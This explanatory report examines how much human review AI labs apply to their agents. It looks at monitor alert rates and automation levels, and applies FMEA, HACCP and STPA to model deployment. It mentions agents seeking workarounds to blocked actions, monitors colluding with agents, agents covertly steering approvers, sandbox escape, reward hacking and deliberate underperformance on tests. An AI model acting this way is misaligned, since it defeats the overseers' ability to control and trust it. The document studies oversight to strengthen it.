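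Anthropic has responded with an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That is good evidence for adding the tool but poor evidence for removing people, because all of those bugs had already got past whatever review existed at the time. Anthropic would have to measure separately how many of the bugs Claude misses are caught by people. The bugs were also ordinary product faults, so the result doesn't show how the reviewer would handle sabotage by another copy of Claude.

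Another of Anthropic's measures has a similar problem. Its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and on the most open-ended tasks Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude judge decides whether a session succeeded, and one condition is that the user didn't have to correct anything. Users who don't look closely find less to correct. Most of the improvement is probably real, since Claude has plainly become better at programming, but less careful supervision would also raise the success rate.

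### Monitor alerts

OpenAI monitors training and evaluation with several automated layers. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether the case needs a person, according to Business Today. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

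A person gets involved when the system raises an alert. OpenAI's guidelines include an automatic pause for high-priority alerts that nobody acknowledges in time. This helps if the engineer is asleep, but an acknowledgment shows only that someone received the alert, and investigating it takes longer. The Insider reports that a monitor can also order the Control Room to stop the model it watches, so some interventions don't have to wait for a person.

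Anthropic uses an online monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect and can block or change them, and an offline monitor that reviews their past actions for problems that develop more slowly. Blocking a single action may not solve much, because agents can and do keep looking for workarounds, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Someone has to notice that the same agent has made forty attempts and work out why.

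### What the published figures count

The press reports several figures on delegation with little explanation, and these figures measure quite different things. The Anthropic figures on oversight come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Press reports such as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give the details. SecurityBrief New Zealand gives the numbers behind OpenAI's rate.

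| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% (November 2026) | Code that Claude wrote | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Whether anyone reviewed it |
| 26% (August 2026) | Work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's AI research and development | How much a mistake in each task would matter |
| 0.001–0.01% (reported March 2026) | About 1,000 coding sessions with moderate-severity alerts, which went to people | Tens of millions of internal coding sessions at OpenAI over five months | Users' supervision of their own sessions |
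| 0.002% (August 2026) | Decisions that the online monitor blocked | More than 1 billion decisions by Anthropic's agents | Human review of any kind |
| 0.1–0.2% | Transcripts that the offline monitor flagged, roughly 100,000 a week | Transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | Other platforms |
| 0.05% | Flagged transcripts that reach a person, about 50 a week | The roughly 100,000 flagged | Every transcript without a flag |

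OpenAI's range is wide because "tens of millions" is vague. A thousand sessions is 0.01% of 10 million and 0.001% of 100 million. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the system, so the share of ordinary sessions that reached a reviewer was lower. No real session triggered the highest severity level. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged everything employees had separately reported, which is more reassuring about problems people notice than about those they miss. The figure predates the monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack in July.

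### How Apollo Research estimated the share that people read

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the flags.

1. The offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. It flags one to two transcripts in every thousand.
3. If the rate is two per thousand, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002, or 50 million transcripts a week. If it is one per thousand, the total is 100 million.
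4. People read about 50 of them. Fifty out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and fifty out of 100 million is 0.00005%.

By this estimate, a person reads one transcript in every one or two million.

The arithmetic is correct, but going by Anthropic's other numbers, the transcripts seem short for agents that can work for hours. About 30,000 agents work on the platform at any one time, or roughly 300 million agent-minutes a week. Spread over 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is three to six minutes each. A billion decisions in August would mean only two to five decisions per transcript. A "transcript" may be a fragment of a longer session, in which case people look at a higher share of whole sessions than the estimate suggests. Alternatively, the published counts may not all cover the same activity.

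The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review. It leaves out ordinary code review, engineers who watch their own agents, and evaluators who read transcripts while testing a new model. The body of the Apollo paper says "dedicated human safety review", but its summary drops that qualification and says people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. Policymakers who read only the summary could easily conclude that nobody looks at the rest, which the evidence doesn't show.

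But even if people read a hundred times as many transcripts in their normal work, the share would be at most 0.01%.

A low share may be enough, because the 50 transcripts are the ones that automated review ranks highest, and if the ranking is good they may include nearly everything that matters. Reading every transcript is impractical. At ten minutes each, Anthropic would need about 420 full-time readers for the flagged transcripts alone and at least 200,000 for all of them. But four extra readers could read nearly a thousand randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week, which would give Anthropic some independent evidence about what its monitors miss.

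### Automation levels

The 26% figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. At AL0, AI is not used in the task. AL1 and AL2 cover lighter forms of assistance. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of the task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4 ("AI leads"), an agent does most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, redirect it when needed and approve the output. At AL5, the AI works with no human involvement.

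To apply the scale, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company arranged them in a tree of 542 items, 378 of them the most specific categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. The evaluator rated more than 90% of the work AL3 or above, and none AL5. Since 26% was at AL4, at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

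Claude's share of leadership had been under 1% in February. The jump since then may make the change in the work look more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. Claude also did the rating, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. Having people rate a small sample would be a useful check.

For oversight, the main difference between AL3 and AL4 is when people look at the work. At AL3 they see the intermediate steps because they connect them, while at AL4 they may see only the request and the result. In one Anthropic project from April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about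 $18,000 of computing, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People supplied the problem and the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment, so no human step between the first experiment and the final score would have exposed a loophole in the rubric.

Pistillo and colleagues read more into the 26% than it supports. In their summary, they take it to mean that important decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, are increasingly passing to AI agents. But a person still approves the output at AL4, and in the body of the paper they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of delegation, with people still making the consequential choices.

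The paper makes a stronger point about averages, which can hide a project that AI leads entirely. If four research projects have 25 tasks each and AI leads 26 of the 100, those could be six or seven tasks in every project, with people closely involved in the rest. They could also be all 25 tasks in one project, where people only approve outputs, and a single task elsewhere. Anthropic would report 26% in both cases. The paper proposes publishing the level for each kind of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads everything.

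It also proposes reporting what agents can use without asking, such as computing power, training runs and test suites. It cites a 2026 RAND paper by Sarma and colleagues, which treats an agent's autonomy as one of several things that determine how much oversight the agent needs. That seems right, because an agent that independently speeds up a small piece of code can do less damage than one that needs approval for its plans but can start large training runs.

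### Human review as the slowest step

The argument for delegating more review rests partly on Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If the part of a process that takes a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

If AI does the research ten times faster on a project with 80 hours of research and 20 hours of human review, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the research took no time, the 20 hours of review would limit the speedup to a factor of five. Halving the review would have saved 10% of the project's time before automation, but afterwards it saves 10 hours out of 28, or 36%. This makes the review much more tempting to cut, even though it is no slower or less useful than before.

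Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Pistillo and colleagues quote a study of Anthropic's own workforce, which found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make a session at most five times faster. The company as a whole would gain less, because an engineer can run several sessions at once, so a waiting session doesn't necessarily delay anybody, and because some of the waiting is for new instructions rather than approval.

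Competition adds to the pressure. A GovAI working paper from September 2026, which the Apollo paper cites, considers whether automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. A company that expected such a speedup might see a few days of human review as a serious handicap. But companies don't always give in to that pressure. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, and it has paused training more than once this year.

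Quality is another argument for delegation. People get tired, approve things they haven't read, and miss bugs that Claude finds. In another Anthropic test, a separate Claude judged Claude Mythos Preview's proposed next step better than the human researcher's in 64% of 129 cases. But Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, and it warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

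The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may fail together with the agents they review. Two people who check the same work often have different training and habits, but a monitor and an agent built from the same model may have the same blind spot, and the agent may even get the monitor to cooperate with it. In those cases, adding a second AI reviewer helps much less than adding an independent one. How much less has to be measured, and the answer is probably different for ordinary bugs and deliberate deception.

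### Decisions never delegated to AI

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise. Their candidates include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, choosing the checkpoint from which development continues, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. The existing policies name human approvers for some of these. Pistillo and colleagues, again citing RAND, say it is unclear which decisions companies would reserve for people however capable the agents became. Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 filing to the US securities regulator that it was considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which.

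A list of this kind largely avoids the argument that human review is a bottleneck, at least for now. Reading every code change takes time every day, while approving a training run happens a few times a year. Suppose the reserved decisions take five days for each new model. If a model takes 180 days to build, that is less than 3% of the schedule. If AI shortened the schedule to 30 days, the same five days would be a sixth of it, and people would push to reduce them. So a company that wants to keep the list should commit to it before the schedule gets that short.

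The weakening of oversight is the hardest item to define because it can happen through many small changes to settings, whereas nobody can start a huge training run without noticing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic offer automated classifiers that block risky actions by coding agents, and users can change which categories a classifier blocks and which exceptions it allows. One exception for a trusted internal tool looks like routine maintenance, but fifty exceptions, some of them proposed by an agent, could amount to a decision that belongs on the list, even though nobody made it as a single decision. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks doesn't help define this item, because it includes choices such as which experiment to run next but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

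People can still rubber-stamp a reserved decision. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option unaided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the underlying problem in 1997, when they distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive who has only an agent's summary, three options and recommendation has only formal authority. To have real authority, the executive needs some evidence not selected by the agent, so reserving decisions for people depends on someone still reading data, transcripts and code.

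## How do other industries map a process to find its handoffs?

An approver can judge only the evidence that reaches them, so assessing an approval means tracing the work from team to team. Manufacturers, hospitals and food companies have methods for this, but AI developers don't seem to use them much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established risk-management and hazard-analysis methods on frontier AI as "comparatively limited". *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that developers of software with machine-learning components seldom use such methods, which take a lot of time and expertise.

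To illustrate what the methods would find, suppose a company wants its employees to use a new checkpoint, with tools that let the model run code and search internal documents. The written procedure has five steps. The evaluation team tests the checkpoint and summarises the results. The platform team, which runs the company's computing systems, builds a sandbox and connects the tools. The security team reviews the setup, the head of safety approves the request, and the platform team switches the model on.

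### Swimlane diagrams and BPMN

A swimlane diagram is a flowchart divided into parallel strips, one for each person, team or system. The mapper chooses where the process starts and ends, lists the steps in between, puts each step in the lane of whoever performs it, and joins the steps with arrows. An arrow that crosses between lanes marks a handoff. At each handoff, the mapper asks exactly what is handed over and whether the receiver checks it.

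The table shows the lanes for one request, as the teams actually handled it. Time runs from left to right.

| Lane | Days 1–3 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Hands over checkpoint 41 | Trains the model a little more and saves checkpoint 42 | | | |
| Evaluation | Tests checkpoint 41 | Writes a two-page summary | | | |
| AI agent | | Condenses 3,000 test transcripts for Evaluation | | | |
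| Platform | | | Builds the sandbox and connects the tools | | Switches on the newest checkpoint, 42 |
| Security | | | | Reviews the list of tools | |
| Head of safety | | | | | Reads the summary and signs, before the switch-on |

Checkpoint 42 goes straight from Post-training to Platform, whose software fetches the newest file, so employees end up with a checkpoint that nobody tested. Post-training did the extra training only to stop the model from breaking off long answers, but nobody has checked whether it changed anything else.

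The head of safety sees two pages. Evaluation sends the transcripts to the AI agent and gets back only the agent's summary. If the agent left out an odd pattern, neither she nor Evaluation would know.

The third fault is that no lane contains a test of whether the sandbox can reach the internet. Platform thinks Security tests this when it reviews "the setup". Security reviews the tools and thinks Platform tested the network while building the sandbox. A missing step is harder to notice on a diagram than a badly designed one, so the mapper should bring a list of the checks that the company's safety claim depends on and look for each of them.

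BPMN is a standard notation for diagrams of this kind. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, published an early version, *Business Process Modeling Notation (BPMN) Specification*, in 2006. Circles mark the start and end, rounded boxes mark tasks, and diamonds mark points where the path divides. According to Method and Style's *What is a "Process"?*, the notation is meant to have precise rules while looking familiar to people who draw flowcharts.

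If the head of safety can refuse a request, the diamond after her approval in a BPMN diagram needs a second arrow showing where a refused request goes. If nobody at the company can say where that arrow leads, the approval probably isn't a gate. BPMN also has different symbols for tasks performed by people and by software, so a diagram can show which reviews the company has delegated to AI.

An outside organisation gets its own container, called a pool. UNICOM Systems explains in a software manual that the mapper can leave a pool empty, as a "black box", and still draw the messages that cross its border. A developer could therefore map which checkpoint it sent to outside testers and what report came back, without knowing how they did their work.

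The mapper has to decide what the lanes stand for. They usually represent parts of an organisation, but BPMN gives them no fixed meaning, according to Software AG's *Lanes*. AI agents should have their own lane. If each lane in the example stood for a department, the AI agent's work would appear in Evaluation's lane, and the diagram would suggest that evaluators had read the transcripts.

### Value-stream mapping

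Value-stream mapping comes from manufacturing, particularly Toyota's factories. The mapper follows one item through the whole process and records how long people or machines work on it at each step and how long it waits in between.

In the example, Platform switches the model on ten working days, or 80 working hours, after Evaluation receives checkpoint 41. The tests take 24 hours, the summary 3, the sandbox and tools 6, the security review 2, the approval 20 minutes and the switch-on 40 minutes. That makes 36 hours of work and 44 hours of waiting. The longest wait, nearly two working days, comes just before the approval.

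The approval stage took 15 hours, but the head of safety spent only 20 minutes of that on the review. A manager who timed only the whole stage might therefore overestimate how much human review was slowing the company down. Giving her a free slot right after the security review would save almost as much time as removing her from the process. The finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input has the same limitation, because it doesn't separate the time people spend reading from the time before they look.

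Working time also gives a rough idea of whether a review was possible. Reading 3,000 transcripts at two minutes each would take 100 hours. In 20 minutes, the head of safety could read the summary and perhaps five transcripts, so the company couldn't truthfully claim that she had reviewed the test transcripts. Even in two full working days, she could have read only about 480 of them, and the time alone wouldn't show how carefully she had read.

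Manufacturers use this method to find and remove waste, and they often count inspection as waste because customers pay only for the product. An AI company that applied the method mechanically would conclude that its reviews only add delay, and it might cut the ones that protect people outside the company.

### Responsibility charts

A RACI chart is a table with tasks down the side and people or teams across the top. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it afterwards). Each task should have at least one R and exactly one A, because when two people are accountable, each can assume the other is dealing with it.

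The mapper learns more by asking each team to fill in the chart alone than by having them fill it in together at a meeting. For the task "test whether the sandbox can reach the internet", Platform marks Security as responsible, and Security marks Platform. Each chart looks complete, but comparing them shows that nobody runs the test. In a meeting, somebody would probably have volunteered to run it from then on, which would fix the problem but conceal that earlier models had been released without it.

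The task "Confirm that the tested checkpoint is the one we switch on" might have no one assigned to it, because the procedure never mentions it. The mapper has to add such tasks from the swimlane diagram.

RACI charts are much less useful for judging the quality of a review. The head of safety is correctly marked A (accountable) for the approval, but the chart would look the same if she had received all 3,000 transcripts. A chart can show who has the authority to approve, but it doesn't record what evidence that person had or how long they spent on it.

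### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way to find and rank the faults in a process before they cause harm. Aerospace and car companies use it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. A team from several disciplines maps the process and lists how each step could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how much harm it could do), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice). It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

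In the example, the team might produce these two rows.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the internet by a route nobody tested | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The summary gives an out-of-date score for a minor test | 4 | 9 | 6 | 216 |

One of these failures could harm people outside the company and the other is a nuisance, but they get the same priority because the method multiplies their scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another score has no clear meaning. The calculation can produce only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000, and some of them come from 24 different combinations of scores.

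The formula also reacts unevenly to small changes. Raising the severity of the internet failure from 9 to 10 adds 24 to its number, while raising the severity of the out-of-date score from 4 to 5 adds 54, which puts this nuisance well ahead of the escape.

Another problem with the detection score is that it is the team's guess about how well the existing reviews work. Platform and Security each believe that the other tests the network. If they sat on the FMEA team, they might reasonably give the internet failure a detection score of 2, and its number would fall from 216 to 54. Their misunderstanding makes the failure dangerous, and it would also move the failure down the list. A team should give a low detection score only if it can name the check that would catch the fault and show that someone performs it.

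It would be safer to look at severity first and investigate every failure rated 9 or 10, regardless of the product of its scores. FMEA also examines failures one at a time, whereas the newer methods STPA and FRAM include harm that arises when every part works as intended.

FMEA can direct attention to handoffs despite its weak arithmetic. *Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*, a systematic review of hospital studies, describes an FMEA in a neonatal intensive care unit. The researchers concluded that most of the repeatable and harmful risks came from poor relations among staff, particularly when patients were transferred or released.

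### How far FMEA teams agree

If FMEA measures something about a process, two competent teams studying the same process should get similar results. Shebl tested this at an English hospital trust in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010). She recruited two teams of seven staff, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both analysed how the hospitals gave adult patients vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys. The teams had the same start and end points and ground rules, and each met four times for 90 minutes.

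The two teams' maps were fairly similar. One team drew 8 main steps and 23 smaller ones, and the other drew 10 and 29. The differences seem to reflect who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included a pharmacy review twice. An AI company can expect the same effect. If nobody from Security helps draw the map, the security review may be reduced to a single box or left out.

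The teams agreed much less about what could go wrong. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so about a third of each team's list matched the other's. That is low for two groups of experts who work for the same trust. Shebl reports the overlap as 17%, which understates the agreement because she divides by the combined total of 100. Two identical lists would score only 50% by this measure.

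The two teams gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 of the failures they shared. For giving the drug to the wrong patient, the first team's number was 12 and the second team's was 168. The first team's numbers ranged from 12 to 168 and the second team's from 32 to 576, and no failure appeared on both teams' lists of the five most urgent. If the hospitals had decided to act on every failure with a number of 168 or more, they would have had 3 failures to fix using one team's numbers and 34 using the other's.

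The study compared two teams on one process, and the teams had different mixes of staff, so it can't separate the unreliability of the method from ordinary differences between people. The ten-point scales probably also widened the gap between their scores. The totals still differed significantly without the detection scores, which one healthcare version of FMEA leaves out at first.

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, also found that team members' individual scores varied considerably, and that the ranking of failures depended on how those scores were combined. They suggest that teams agree on each score through discussion. That may well help members understand one another, but Shebl's teams reached their scores by consensus and the teams' scores still differed widely. A British hospital staff member quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz* said that the scores change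 dramatically if a team's members change halfway through.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Twenty-two reports concerned the process that the teams had analysed, and 13 described a kind of failure on the lists. Of the 9 that the teams had missed, 7 were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. The numbers are small, and incident reports leave out whatever nobody noticed or bothered to report. Still, the missed reports illustrate how people who go through a process step by step tend to think of ways to do each step badly and can forget that someone may not do it at all, whether the step is giving a dose or running a test on an AI model.

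FMEA also takes a lot of staff time. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) estimates that a typical healthcare FMEA takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours in total (quoted in Westgard, 2012, *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*). The paper also argues that the numerical scores give "an unwarranted impression of objectivity and precision".

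An AI company could still benefit from the first half of the exercise. Shebl's two teams found about 83 different failures between them, so either team alone would have missed about 33 that the other found. It would therefore make sense to run two teams separately, combine their lists, add past incidents, and treat the scores as a starting point for discussion. Outsiders shouldn't compare one company's scores with another's. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* warns against comparing scores across treatment sites even within a single radiotherapy seminar, because a different group scored each site.

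### Critical control points in food safety

Food companies use a method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control point), which focuses on the few steps where losing control could make the food unsafe. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards from two United Nations agencies, sets out how to apply it. A company first draws a flow diagram of everything that goes into the product and everything that happens to it, including outsourced work and anything that goes back through an earlier step. It then lists the specific hazards at each step, such as "metal from broken blades after chopping" rather than "contamination".

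For each significant hazard, the company takes the steps one at a time and answers up to four questions.

1. Can general good practice, such as routine cleaning, control the hazard well enough at this step? If so, the step is not a critical control point.
2. If not, does a specific control for the hazard exist here? If there is none, this step is not a critical control point either, and the company looks at the later steps.
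3. If a control exists, will a later step remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, that later step should be the critical control point.
4. If no later step will do that, can this one? If so, it is a critical control point. If not, the company has to change the step, the process or the product.

In the AI example, one hazard is that employees get a checkpoint nobody tested. At the approval step, careful file names might help but can't be relied on, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is also no, because the head of safety receives a document that doesn't show which file Platform will switch on. Her approval is therefore not a critical control point for this hazard, although it is the only step in the procedure that a senior person signs.

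At the switch-on, Platform's software could compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the checkpoint Evaluation tested, and block the file if the two differ. The switch-on is a critical control point because this check could stop the wrong file and no later step comes before employees start using the model. The check works only if Evaluation records the fingerprint during its tests. The Codex Alimentarius counts both steps as critical control points when their controls work in combination.

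Finding the critical control points is only the start. For each one, the company has to set a critical limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable, monitor it, decide beforehand what to do when the limit is broken, have someone verify that all this works, and keep records. Applied to network access in the example, the requirements would look like this:

- **Critical limit:** none of 200 different attempts to reach the internet from inside the sandbox succeeds.
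- **Monitoring:** a Platform engineer runs the attempts before the switch-on and after every change to the network settings, then signs a record of the result and the time. Someone with the knowledge and authority to act on a bad result evaluates it.
- **Corrective action:** Platform cuts the model's access. Because nobody tests the network continuously, the team also has to work out what the model could have done since the last test it passed.
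- **Verification:** a Security engineer, who doesn't run the routine tests, repeats some of the attempts and reads the records before employees get the model.

This arrangement also ends the confusion between the Platform and Security teams. Platform does the monitoring and Security does the verification, and the Codex Alimentarius requires different people to do each.

It also lets some small food businesses reduce paperwork by recording only the occasions when something went wrong. This would be a poor choice for an AI company, because a month with no entries could mean that every test passed or that nobody ran one.

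HACCP suits network tests and fingerprints better than it suits human judgment. A critical limit has to be something people can measure or observe, and the company needs scientific evidence that keeping to the limit controls the hazard. An equipment manufacturer can run a study to find the right time, temperature and layer depth for roasting nuts. An AI company could require its head of safety to read 50 transcripts, but no comparable study shows that 50 are enough to reveal a model that deliberately does badly on tests. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas bacteria behave the same whether or not anyone measures the temperature.

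Even so, the second question is worth asking about any sign-off. If the approver cannot detect a particular fault, the company needs to control that fault at another step or change what the approver receives.

### Walking through real cases

The Codex Alimentarius requires somebody who knows the work to compare a company's flow diagram with what happens on site "during all stages and hours of operation" and to correct the diagram where the two differ.

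In the AI example, a map drawn from the written procedure would have one box where Evaluation tests "the checkpoint" and another where Platform switches on "the checkpoint". Both boxes would be accurate, but the map wouldn't show that these were two different checkpoints. Interviews might not help either, because everyone in Platform and Security could honestly say that the company tests network access, and a mapper who heard this from both teams would feel quite sure of it.

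In a walk-through, the mapper picks a model that employees are already using and works backwards, asking at each handoff for the object itself rather than a description of it. For example, the mapper looks for a test report that matches the running model's fingerprint, but finds only a report for checkpoint 41. The head of safety opens the file she read before signing, which is two pages long. The Platform and Security teams each refer the mapper to the other for the network test results.

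Walking through one case isn't enough, because many faults happen only some of the time. If one approval in five involved the wrong checkpoint, a single walk-through would have a 20% chance of finding the fault, five would have a 67% chance and ten an 89% chance. Choosing cases at random prevents managers from offering their tidiest one, but the mapper should also add some awkward cases, such as a request that went through on a weekend or one where somebody retrained the model halfway through.

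Watching people work has limits too. After the two hospital teams had drawn their maps, Shebl shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, and watched ward rounds and nurses at work. The main steps she saw matched both maps, but she had already seen the maps, so this was not a fully independent check. Shebl and colleagues report that she couldn't directly observe nurses taking laboratory results by phone or doctors looking results up on the computer, because these happened at unpredictable times. She asked staff about them instead. Both teams had listed failure to check the results as a possible error, so one of the most important reviews was also one of the hardest to observe. An approver who opens a report at eleven at night is equally hard to observe, but the software usually logs the visit, so a mapper can check the map against those records.

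## What do hazard-analysis methods find when they are applied to AI development?

FMEA looks for steps that could go wrong, but harm can also occur when every step goes as planned. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT set out in the 2018 *STPA Handbook*, is a way to find such harm. The handbook explains that some accidents come from unsafe interactions between components, even if no component has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer shuts off a thruster while the craft is still in the air. The software works as designed, but its information about the craft's position is wrong.

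### The four steps of STPA

Suppose a company is using reinforcement learning to train a model that writes code. An AI monitor sends alerts to a safety engineer on call. She can order the run to stop, and an infrastructure team carries out her order.

The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the model damaging another organisation's computers. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as the model being able to reach computers outside its sandbox. Each hazard can be turned into a safety constraint. Here, the model must not be able to reach those computers, and if it does, the company must notice and cut it off.

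The second step is to draw the control structure. Its arrows point down for orders and up for information, whereas the arrows in a swimlane diagram follow the work. The engineer is a controller, the training run is the process she controls, her order to stop is a control action, and the alerts are feedback. She also has a "process model", which is her picture of what the run is doing, and some rule for deciding when to act.

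In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities.

| How the order to stop could be unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model is attacking an outside server, and the engineer does not order a stop | The attack continues |
| Given when it causes a hazard | She stops the run while the infrastructure team's software is halfway through replacing the network rules | The network stays open |
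| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She orders the stop after the model has copied files to the internet, or has the logging system shut down before the run | The files are gone, or nobody can find out what the model did last |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She lifts the stop before anyone has closed the gap in the network, or keeps it so long that researchers move their work to a cluster with weaker monitoring | The model can escape again |

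A needless stop is unsafe only if it leads to a hazard. One such stop mostly costs money, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can make staff less willing to order or obey the next one.

The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a safe one might not work. Carlucci and colleagues describe four questions that Thomas developed for this purpose. Applied to a stop that comes too late, they could produce these answers:

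1. Did the controller have correct information and still act unsafely? The engineer reads the alert at once, but company rules require the head of research to agree, and he is on a plane.
2. Was her information late, missing or wrong? The alert is in a queue behind 400 others.
3. Did she give the right order, but nobody carried it out properly? The infrastructure team stops another run with a similar name.
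4. Did the order take effect without having the result she expected? The run stops, but other systems are already using code that the model wrote.

### Feedback and authority

If the company let the engineer stop any run without asking, only the first of these four scenarios would disappear. In the second, she would have full authority to stop the run but no reason to use it.

Slow feedback can delay a shutdown more than a slow stop mechanism does. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert took up to 15 minutes to arrive and the responder took another three to open it. The Control Room needs up to 35 seconds to carry out a stop order. If the same delays recurred and the responder ordered a stop immediately on opening the alert, the model could run for up to about 18 and a half minutes before being stopped, with the stop itself accounting for 3% of that time. Halving the time to the alert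 would save seven and a half minutes, whereas making the stop instantaneous would save 35 seconds.

Feedback also has to show the problems that the engineer needs to catch. A graph of the model's average score, for example, would hide reward hacking from the engineer, and it would mislead a more senior or more diligent person just as badly. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when the controller's process model (its understanding of the system it controls) is incorrect.

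An employee who reads the transcripts and sees the cheating but has nobody to tell can't control the run either. For every oversight point, an analyst therefore has to trace both the orders going down and the information coming up.

### What analysts found with developers' help

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three real projects. The first was software that developers in the Netherlands were building to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Rismani held a preliminary meeting with the developers but relied mainly on a published paper. The second was a system that Canadian researchers were building to set insulin doses using reinforcement learning, and the analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers. The third was the use of image generators to make storyboards for videos, which was analyzed using eight interviews and a workshop with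 15 participants.

Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each project. In one diagram for the image generators, a responsible-AI analyst gives a product manager safety requirements for the training data, and the manager passes them to a data scientist. The data scientist sends nothing back to the analyst, so the analyst can't tell whether the dataset meets the requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need an approval step for data quality.

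Someone who tested the dataset, the filters and the model separately could easily miss this gap, because it lies between two people. Missing feedback between teams was a common problem across the three projects. For example, model developers often used datasets that another group had collected and processed, and had no way to report problems to that group.

The sepsis diagrams showed that a workplace rule can reverse who controls whom. The software's warning is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software controls the doctors, even though its code hasn't changed. The same could happen to an engineer who must follow an AI monitor's recommendation.

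These projects show that STPA can work for AI development when developers answer the analyst's questions, but none of them involved an AI agent or the training of a frontier model.

Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, studied a tool built at their employer, The Aerospace Corporation. The tool uses language models to read managers' weekly reports and flag risks that might affect several customers, and people then review the flags. One hazard was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. The company would then miss the risk even if the language models worked perfectly and the reviewers read every flag. Crombie and Byrne proposed guidance telling managers to report problems, and a count of how many problems were reported and by whom.

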